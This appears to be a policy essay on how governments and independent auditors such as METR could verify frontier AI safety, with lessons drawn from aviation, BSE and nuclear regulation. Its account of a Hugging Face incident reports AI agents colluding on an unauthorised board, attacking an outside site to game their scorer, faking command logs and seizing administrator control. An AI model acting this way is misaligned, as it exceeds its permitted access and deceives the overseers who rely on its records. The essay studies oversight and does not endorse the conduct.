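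After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a separate arrangement with China for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on what Trump calls super intelligence, with the next exchange due by November. The incident channel could be valuable if an AI agent crossed a border and each side suspected the other of an attack. It would not let either government inspect the other's models, so neither could use it to assure its own public about them.

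National testing institutes also cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July 2026. In 2025 members ran a joint exercise on testing agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber risks. AISI also has bilateral arrangements with Australia and Germany, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Shared methods would help countries trust each other's results, but an institute without access to a model still has to rely on someone else's report of what the model did.

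### What a government could honestly certify today

Officials need to make clear which findings are their own. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares' book, describes policymakers in Washington who think AI companies have their systems under control, and people in the industry who expect regulation to solve the problem. If each group relied on the other, a government could repeat a developer's assurances as though it had checked them.

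With the access AISI has now, a British government could sign something like this, in which the model, the dates and the numbers are again invented:

> In November 2026 we tested a version of Model M that its developer gave us before release. In a simulation, with the developer's filters off, it acted outside its task in 12 of 100 runs. With the filters on, we found no such action in 100 runs. We have not tested later versions or the models the developer uses only internally. The developer can end our access. We know of no reliable evidence that today's safeguards will be adequate for much more capable models.

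The last sentence is close to what AISI has told the prime minister. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned him on 29 November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They wrote that current safety techniques "have significant limitations", in a passage quoted by The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They added that there was no reliable evidence the techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read that sentence to a parliamentary committee with the uncertainty left in.

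CAISI could perhaps sign a similar statement about more models, if the White House let it publish one. The AI Office could replace the sentence about access with one about its legal powers, but it would first have to test the model. None of the three could certify that every frontier developer's internal agents were contained, because AISI and CAISI see only what developers agree to show them, and the AI Office mostly has to wait until a model is on the market.

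## Can independent auditors do the checking?

A private auditor could work inside a developer's laboratory if the developer agreed, which AISI and CAISI mostly can't do. The auditor would read the logs, question the staff, and publish a conclusion without revealing the trade secrets behind it. Accountants already check companies' books this way. The White House Accord calls for its signatories to have an external auditor, but it doesn't specify who the auditor should be or what they may see.

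### What an audit could establish

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out the fullest plan for such a profession in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want outsiders with secure access to non-public information to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and to judge developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Several of the researchers work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get some of the auditing work, so they have an interest in the proposal.

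They would audit the whole company, because an accurate audit of one model can miss a danger elsewhere. A developer runs many models at once, and the public one is often the best-behaved. An auditor who examined ChatGPT in early July might have correctly reported that it was well controlled, and missed the research prototype that was about to break into Hugging Face. A developer can also loosen a filter or connect a new tool the week after the audit, or combine components that are safe separately into an unsafe system. The auditor therefore needs to examine the models, the software around them, the computing hardware, and how people in the company make decisions. Training a large model takes a lot of computing, so a gap in the hardware records could reveal a model that nobody had mentioned.

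Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit. The statements in this table are invented, to show what each level might let an auditor say about loss of control:

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What it might say | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; \$300,000–600,000 | One system, tested from outside with filters on and off, and a few internal documents | "In three weeks we found no sign that Model M can evade its monitors." | Abilities that are hard to draw out, other models, any deliberate concealment |
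| AAL-2 | Months; \$1 million or more | Some of the models' inner workings, samples of logs, records of incidents and computing, staff in several departments | "We repeated the company's tests of M, and staff followed the release rules." | Systems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Years; several million dollars a year | Everything, with continuous monitoring | "We can see every major training run and internal deployment, and we found no breach of the agreed limits." | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, weaknesses unknown to the whole industry |
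| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, plus tamper-evident hardware records and surprise inspections by several teams | "The company is running no hidden models, even if it is trying to deceive us." | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The levels mainly rank how hard it would be for a company to mislead its auditor, by accident or on purpose. They depend much less on how well anyone understands the models. An auditor at the highest level could confirm that a developer had declared every model, but might not recognise one that was hiding its aims.

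The plan also leaves out most of what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control. Brundage and colleagues cover a developer's inability to monitor or correct its systems but exclude gradual social changes, such as people losing skills as they rely on AI. For the risks it covers, the plan sensibly has each finding state its assumptions and lapse when they stop being true, much as the promise about Model M ends in June.

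In January 2026 the paper recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It described AAL-4 as not yet feasible. With heavy investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, though both dates were very uncertain.

### How far auditors have got

Most of the published work is arguably at AAL-1 or slightly above it. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol fits AAL-1 because it covered one model and relied partly on OpenAI's own figures. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February risk report, METR read five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and a draft internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR saw much more than the public did, but most of it was still Anthropic's own account of itself.

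Other projects have gone further in particular areas. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) went beyond products on sale to assess the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR also lists two exercises in which researchers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor a developer's internal agents, one at Anthropic in the spring and one at OpenAI in the autumn. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. This is direct evidence of the kind AAL-2 calls for, but it covers only one part of each company.

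METR's report of 5 November on Anthropic shows the value and limits of deep access. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and let it interview researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the speed-up. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whose colleagues wrote the report, said that on her reading Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That same month, Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach its threshold for self-improvement. Part of an auditor's job is to challenge a developer's judgment of whether it has crossed such a threshold.

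Readers can't easily tell who is right, though. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's statement that Anthropic's redactions covered some of the key findings behind its conclusions about risk, including the analysis of what might slow the acceleration down. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other laboratories how to go faster. The second reason is serious, since publishing the details could increase the risk METR was measuring. But it wouldn't rule out showing them to a regulator or a second auditor.

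### Evaluators with a desk

Embedded evaluators would work inside the company instead of visiting. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment, as on its models. Apollo has since become one of OpenAI's evaluators and so benefits from the idea, but OpenAI's own chronology supports it, since the warning signs began in May.

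In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators access like that of Anthropic's own risk teams, and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman made a matching pledge, and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who knew about the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another simultaneously. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

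Anthropic's position had softened by 15 October, when it announced its terms with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

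Other evaluators get less. Those in Anthropic's lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, starts in this tier. Evaluators in a middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. Anthropic says it wants new partners to learn how its models work before it gives them more freedom. That may be practical, but it also lets the company see how an evaluator behaves before deciding how much that evaluator may say.

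Even METR can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. The first two exclusions are easy to defend, but architecture can bear directly on control, as with the looped design of OpenAI's Astra. If Anthropic made a similar change, an evaluator who couldn't see it might notice that the model's written reasoning had become less informative without learning why. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Anthropic itself would decide whether the stakes were high enough.

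OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, among them Apollo, METR and the research company Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choices but says the arrangement does not provide the employee-level access Altman had pledged. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge. The accord is easier to satisfy because it has no provision on employee-level access. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot will lead to a fuller arrangement.

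In a later thezvi post, he makes the same complaint about the laboratories generally, and blames the cost and annoyance of protecting intellectual property more than bad faith. His criticism fits OpenAI's first phase better than METR's access at Anthropic, which resembles an employee's apart from the exclusions. Neither arrangement has a legal basis yet, so either company could end its own.

### Six days at OpenAI

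The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach began on much weaker terms. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. On 29 July, they agreed with OpenAI to spend two days on its premises. After they asked questions and pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days.

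By the end they had about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. To analyse the material, they used roughly \$400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, about as much as Brundage and colleagues expect an entire AAL-1 audit to cost.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. These findings are fairly solid, because the investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages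 to their senders and concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

Other conclusions were weaker, for different reasons:

| Limit on the investigation | What it left uncertain |
|---|---|
| The investigators could not query the main model. OpenAI said it had locked the model away from its own researchers too. | What caused the behaviour. They could not change an agent's instructions and see whether it still attacked. |
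| OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected for signs of the intrusion. The larger set that followed covered agents that had used the message board. | How common the behaviour was. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the sample says little about those that never found the board. |
| Agents had faked some of their recorded commands in about 7% of the transcripts. By 19 July agents also had administrator-level control of a system that stored the messages, and OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July. | Whether the record was intact. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages materially, but could not rule it out. |
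| GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and copies of the same model had taken part in the incident. | The agents' motives. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and it made errors that the investigators missed for some time. |

Sol once summarised an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face repository without making clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that Sol was lying, but said they might not have noticed if it had been. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected that the method would fail catastrophically if models were scheming together. That seems right, and METR concedes that the method was not robust to deception by its analysis agents. But three people could not have read over a thousand very long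 transcripts themselves in six days. A model from a different developer might have been safer to use, although OpenAI would then have had to give a competitor's system access to its agents' reasoning.

The agreed questions were also narrow. They did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked or whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate. The day before signing, METR had published its own account of what such investigations should cover. It wanted outsiders to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, but METR got neither kind of access. The public can therefore learn a lot from its report about what the agents did in July, but very little about whether they would do it again.

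OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, and some of the others were paraphrased. A statement on the first page says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to the report's conclusions. Such a statement is useful because someone who has seen the redacted material tells readers how much the redactions matter, though readers have to trust the person who signs it.

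### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

METR says its work depends on strong working relationships with companies. It also admits, unusually, that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting investigators in after serious incidents affected its judgement calls when drafting, editing and redacting its report. It stands by its conclusions. This admission makes METR more credible than an auditor who denies feeling any such pressure, but the pressure is real and does not come from fees.

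METR's *Featured Research* states that METR doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts access to their models and free use of them. It can afford this because it has other funding. In August it reported raising commitments of around \$71 million in six months. If continuous auditing cost \$5 million a year per company, consistent with the estimate of several million, covering the six developers that signed the accord would cost \$30 million a year. Donors could pay for that, at least for a while, and governments easily could.

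Access is harder to replace than funding, because an evaluator has nothing to evaluate if developers stop inviting it in. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. In September evaluators published their own minimum conditions, including control over findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed them.

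Critics also object to the auditors themselves. David Sacks has charged that private auditors such as METR are prone to conflicts of interest, according to an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times. Some of the ties between auditors and developers are personal. In 2022 the funder Open Philanthropy recommended about \$1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later separated. Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the funder, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. That connection is indirect and several years old, and a grant to METR's former parent organisation is poor evidence that METR favours Anthropic now. METR's main answer is that it takes no money from the companies for this work. The November report, which many readers found alarming, is also hard to explain as a favour to a company about to sell shares.

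Working closely with a company's staff may affect auditors' judgement more than old grants do. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that seating auditors among employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo worries that auditors will go to the Friday drinks and come to see the staff as friends. Yet he also says that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Talking to staff could keep an embedded evaluator well informed but also make them reluctant to embarrass anyone. Rotating evaluators regularly might help, but each new one would have to learn how the company works.

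To limit some of these conflicts, Anthropic says its evaluators must have no stake in the company and must not depend on it financially or operationally. According to Clubic, METR's embedded team also keeps its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. The field is so small and closely connected that this separation is needed. Brundage and colleagues would add cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, public disclosure of financial ties, and standard contracts that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

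Developers' fears about leaks have some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. An auditor with access to six laboratories would be a very attractive target.

### What changed when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on how much these arrangements matter comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment in the state of Gujarat. The state required certain plants to have private auditors measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Working with the state regulator, the researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules for two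 years. These plants were randomly assigned auditors, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other technicians returned to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the new rules also gave accurate auditors higher pay.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (airborne soot and dust). The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors therefore passed 93% of plants, although only 41% were within the limit, so at least 52 of every 93 plants that passed, or 56%, were over it.

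Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some of the same audit firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference didn't come from hiring more honest people. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters.

By refusing payment, METR removes one of the incentives that corrupted auditing in Gujarat, but another remains because the developer still chooses the auditor. The researchers in the Gujarat trial introduced random assignment, the central fund and the repeat checks together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. It is therefore unclear whether an unpaid auditor chosen by the company would be nearly as honest as one assigned at random.

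Random assignment would also work differently in AI, because only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could measure smoke. A public body could still choose the auditor, even from a short list. Repeat checks are harder to copy. If two technicians get different readings at the same chimney, one of them has probably made a mistake or lied, but two competent evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model is hiding its aims. The lesson from Gujarat therefore applies best to claims about containment, such as whether every running model has a monitor, because a second team can check them by comparing the same lists.

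Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that could punish a plant. Under present terms, an embedded evaluator that finds an AI developer has lost track of its agents can do little more than publish the finding.

### Licensing the checkers

American states have started to legislate on AI auditors. California's AB 1405, as proposed in 2025, required them to enrol with a state agency and gave people a way to report misconduct by auditors. The public can see from enrolment who the auditors are, but enrolment alone does not test whether they do good work.

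California's SB 813 was more ambitious. In its original 2025 form, the state would have designated private bodies to certify AI developers' safety measures, and certified developers would have had a defence if someone sued over harm their models caused. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek a certificate, and an equally strong reason to choose the least demanding certifier. The defence also conflicts with Amodei's view that compliance shouldn't shield companies from liability. California has since signed both measures into law. Illinois's SB 315 also gives outside auditors a role.

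The idea behind SB 813 resembles a proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. A government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of a certain kind of failure. It would license private regulators that showed they could achieve those results, and require every developer to hire one. The regulators would write the detailed rules, inspect the developers and compete for their business. The government would check the regulators' results and withdraw the licences of those that fell short.

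Private regulators could match developers' salaries and change their methods faster than a legislature can, and they would have a reason to invent cheaper tests. But a developer that chooses its own regulator may prefer a lenient one to an inventive one, as Gujarat's factories did. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies paid by the issuers of mortgage securities gave top grades to many securities that later failed.

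Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by watching results. That could work for frequent, visible failures, but it is a poor safeguard against a rare catastrophe. Suppose that developers under a strict regulator have a 0.1% chance a year of an irreversible loss of control, and those under a lenient one have a 1% chance. After five years, the strict regulator has a 99.5% chance of a clean record (0.999⁵) and the lenient one a 95.1% chance (0.99⁵). The government would very likely see two clean records, even though the risk was ten times higher under one regulator. It would have to compare the regulators' methods and near misses instead, which takes the technical judgement it had hoped to get from the regulators.

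Paying private regulators for each problem they find may not help either. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled such a market in *Both Eyes Open* (2023). They warn that developers would adjust their behaviour to how hard regulators were looking, which would discourage regulators from improving their methods. They recommend that the government pay each regulator unless it discovers that the regulator missed something it should have caught. This scheme would still require someone to check for problems the regulators missed.

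Brundage and colleagues would give that job to an auditor of auditors, modelled on the board that has overseen American companies' accountants since the Enron scandal. It would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. At the higher assurance levels, an oversight body would also receive unredacted reports. If such a body had existed in November, it could have read the passages that Anthropic removed from METR's report and told the public whether they supported METR's conclusion.

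## What happened in aviation, nuclear power and food safety?

Brundage and colleagues took their idea of an auditor of auditors from accounting, but they also looked at aviation, nuclear power and food, where people have relied on assurances of safety for much longer. Four cases from these industries are especially well documented. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner crashed in October 2018 and again in March 2019, killing 346 people. British ministers told the public that beef was safe during an epidemic of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"), which was later found to have infected people. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished the agency. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

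| | 737 MAX | BSE | AEC | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who produced the evidence | Boeing | Government vets and scientists | Reactor companies and the AEC's laboratories | The company running the plant |
| Who checked it | Largely Boeing employees acting for the regulator | Scientific committees that ministers appointed | AEC staff and a panel of outside advisers | INPO's inspectors and, separately, the public regulator |
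| Who accepted the risk | The Federal Aviation Administration | Ministers | The AEC's commissioners | The public regulator, which licenses the plant |
| Who told the public | Boeing and the regulator | Ministers and their chief medical officer | The AEC | The public regulator, since INPO's reports are confidential |

### Boeing's employees certify Boeing's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers, so the 737 MAX had the prior approval that AI models lack. But the FAA delegates some of the checking to manufacturers under a programme that Congress mandated, as Good Morning America explained in its coverage of the crashes. Boeing paid the employees who did this work, although they were supposed to represent the FAA's interests. According to Brundage and colleagues, Boeing ended up certifying 96% of the MAX's parts.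 They also cite internal surveys in which 39% of these employees reported undue pressure from managers and 29% feared the consequences of raising safety concerns.

Both crashes involved software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings in both cases. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds, but one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten in a flight simulator. According to House investigators quoted by Business Jet Traveler, Boeing kept this result from the FAA and the airlines, and no rule required it to disclose it. A regulator's power to demand documents is of little use when it doesn't know they exist. The investigators called Boeing's silence "inconceivable and inexcusable" and argued for a duty to disclose.

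The main official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote. Levin's *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (2020) summarises its findings as failures by Boeing's engineers, deception by the company and significant errors in government oversight. According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, the investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing on several design issues, so the agency had the relevant expertise in those disputes but didn't use it.

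Brundage and colleagues argue that public agencies struggle to match private salaries and keep specialists, and that this strengthens the case for having private auditors check AI under public oversight. The Boeing 737 MAX case shows that a manufacturer's own employees are poor substitutes for independent checkers. It is weaker evidence for private auditors, because public experts whose managers could not overrule them might have done just as well.

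After the first crash, the FAA had the kind of risk estimate that a public assurance needs, but it reassured the public without disclosing it. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet. The agency reminded pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. Two days later, on 12 March 2019, the FAA still said publicly that it saw no basis for grounding the aircraft. It grounded the MAX the next day. Passengers learned of the estimate only in December 2019, when the House committee released it.

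The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the aircraft "was compliant and not safe". In 2020 Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers. Those reforms address the pressure on Boeing's employees, but DeFazio's complaint would apply to any company that followed inadequate rules.

### British ministers and beef

British vets identified BSE in cattle in 1986. The leading theory was that it would behave like scrapie, a related sheep disease that had caused people no apparent harm in some two centuries. In February 1989 a scientific working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood judged the risk to humans remote, but warned that the implications would be extremely serious if it was wrong. The public heard the judgement more clearly than the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old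 daughter a beefburger on camera. Stephen Dorrell, a later health secretary, said there was "no conceivable risk from beef" and regretted the words after the official inquiry, according to BBC News' *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000).

Dorrell announced on 20 March 1996 that BSE had probably infected humans. The human form, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, has since killed 178 people in Britain.

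The BSE Inquiry, led by Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000. Its *Findings and Conclusions* found that the government's campaign of reassurance had been a mistake, but did not accuse the government of lying. It found that ministers and officials had sincerely thought the risk remote and wanted to prevent an overreaction. Dorrell made a similar defence when he told the BBC that the scientific advice had been given in good faith. That seems to be true, which shows that officials' sincerity does little to protect the public.

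Over the years, new findings threw doubt on the comparison between BSE and scrapie, including the death in 1990 of a cat with a similar disease. The BSE Inquiry found that officials had not concealed these findings, but had never told the public that BSE now seemed more likely to be transmissible to humans. Anyone could read about the cat, but few people could work out what its death meant for the safety of eating beef. A developer could make the same mistake by publishing every test result in a system card without telling the public that its staff had become more worried.

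The absence of human cases in 1990 was also poor evidence that beef was safe. The disease takes years to appear, so few cases were likely by then even if beef was dangerous.

The assurance that beef was safe also depended on slaughterhouses obeying a safety rule. From November 1989 the law in England and Wales banned cattle brain, spinal cord and certain other organs from human food. In 1995 government inspectors found slaughterhouses leaving pieces of spinal cord on carcasses. Ministers had told the public that beef was safe without checking well enough that slaughterhouses were following the rule. In a Commons debate recorded in Hansard (2001), Nick Brown, then agriculture minister, said the Phillips inquiry had found that a political desire for deregulation made the enforcement failures worse. He added that ministers had known since February 1988 that civil servants were concerned about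 human health. Brown was attacking the previous government, so he had a motive to stress these points, but he was citing the inquiry's findings.

The agriculture ministry had looked after both farmers and the people who ate their products. In 2000 the government gave the job of protecting consumers to a new Food Standards Agency, which has a legal right to publish its own advice. After the inquiry, the agency's chairman, Sir John Krebs, pledged that "never again will vital information on food safety risks be withheld", as Just Food reported. The right to publish makes that pledge easier to keep. The AI testing institutes in Britain and the United States have no comparable guarantee, and the American one has stopped publishing its research.

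### One agency to promote nuclear power and regulate it

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had the same double job by law. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000), an official history, describes how the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the agency to encourage a private nuclear industry while protecting the public from it. The AEC also built nuclear weapons. Much of the urgency to develop nuclear power came from fear that the Soviet Union would win what one commissioner called a "nuclear power race". Another commissioner, Willard Libby, thought the great danger was that unnecessary regulation would end the technology before it could develop.

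In 1956 a group of electricity companies led by Detroit Edison asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) for permission to build an advanced reactor on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers reported privately that there was not enough information to be sure it could operate there "without public hazard". While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony. The agency offered Congress the advisers' report only if it stayed confidential, and refused to give it to the governor of Michigan. The commissioners then voted three to one to grant the construction permit. They added the word "conditional", meaning that the companies would have to answer the safety questions before running the reactor. One commissioner said that waiting for the answers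 might delay "a very important program".

The reactor partly melted in October 1966, when a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant. Nobody was hurt. The advisers may not have foreseen that particular fault, but they had been right that the evidence was thin.

By then the industry was building much larger plants than anyone had run, which Walker calls "design by extrapolation". Designs reached 1,000 megawatts when operating experience was limited to reactors of about 200 megawatts or less. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about half while its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%, so each employee had, on average, almost five times as much work (7 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 4.7).

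Regulators had based their case for safety mainly on the assumption that the containment building would hold in the radioactivity even if the core melted. In 1967 a task force concluded that in a large reactor it might not, so public safety came to depend on the emergency cooling system preventing a meltdown. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. About 90% of the emergency water ran out of the broken pipe without reaching the core. The test was not conclusive, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways. Still, the AEC tried to keep the result from the public and from the congressional committee that oversaw it, partly because the news might have slowed new licences and endangered White House support for another reactor programme. The AEC had already diverted money to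 that programme from safety research on existing designs.

The AEC acknowledged that accidents could happen, and Walker credits it with using the available science carefully in its early rules. But it treated growth as the more immediate need whenever growth and safety conflicted. Over time this damaged the agency's credibility, so even its accurate statements about safety became less valuable.

Weaker forms of separation did not solve the problem. After the dispute of 1956, congressional staff considered creating two agencies but advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory body would have trouble recruiting. The AEC put its regulators under their own director in 1961 and moved them to different premises in 1963, but they still answered to the same commissioners. By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission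 (NRC). Supporters had good reason to want this, since approval from a discredited regulator would do little for the industry. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) dates the law that split the AEC to 11 October 1974 and the opening of the two successor agencies to 19 January 1975. The NRC took over regulation, and the other agency took over research and development.

Just over four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Separation had removed a conflict of interest, but it did not ensure that the new regulator would notice danger.

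### Nuclear companies inspect one another

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but recovered in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer wrote a memo warning that the same error could uncover the core in other circumstances. The warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island, who made the same error when a valve stuck open there in March 1979. John Kemeny's presidential commission, which investigated the accident, told the industry to set standards of excellence and evaluate its own plants. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened before the end of the year.

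Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the standard study of how INPO worked. Teams of INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other nuclear companies spent a week or two at a plant, watching how people operated and maintained it. They compared what they saw with good practice elsewhere, a higher standard than compliance with the law. INPO then graded the plant and, at private meetings, told the chief executives how every company had done, so the head of a badly run plant had to face his peers. INPO also collected reports of minor failures and sent the lessons to everyone, which might have got the Davis-Besse warning to the people who needed it.

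Rees's title, *Hostages of Each Other*, explains why nuclear executives cared about their competitors' safety. After Three Mile Island, they believed that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor, so each company depended on how safely the worst operator in the country ran its plants. The same can happen in other industries. According to Brundage and colleagues, formula contaminated with melamine put thousands of Chinese babies in hospital in 2008, and consumers distrusted Chinese milk products for at least a decade.

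Law and insurance made nuclear companies financially dependent on one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government agreed to provide \$500 million of cover per accident on top of the \$60 million available from private insurers. In 1975, Congress changed the scheme so that all reactor owners would owe a share of the claims after a large accident. The companies' mutual insurer also considered INPO's grades when setting premiums. A utility that ran its own plant safely could therefore lose money because of another utility's carelessness.

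Persuasion was not always enough. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a damning assessment, and the company's chief executive and president soon left. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended on the NRC, since executives listened to their peers partly because the regulator could close their plants.

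Unplanned automatic shutdowns at nuclear plants fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, but it is hard to say how much. The NRC tightened its rules and plants installed better simulators in the same years, and every company with a nuclear plant joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare. In the chemical industry, some firms did not join the voluntary safety and environmental programme, Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that its members improved no faster than other firms. At that time the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalties for members that ignored it.

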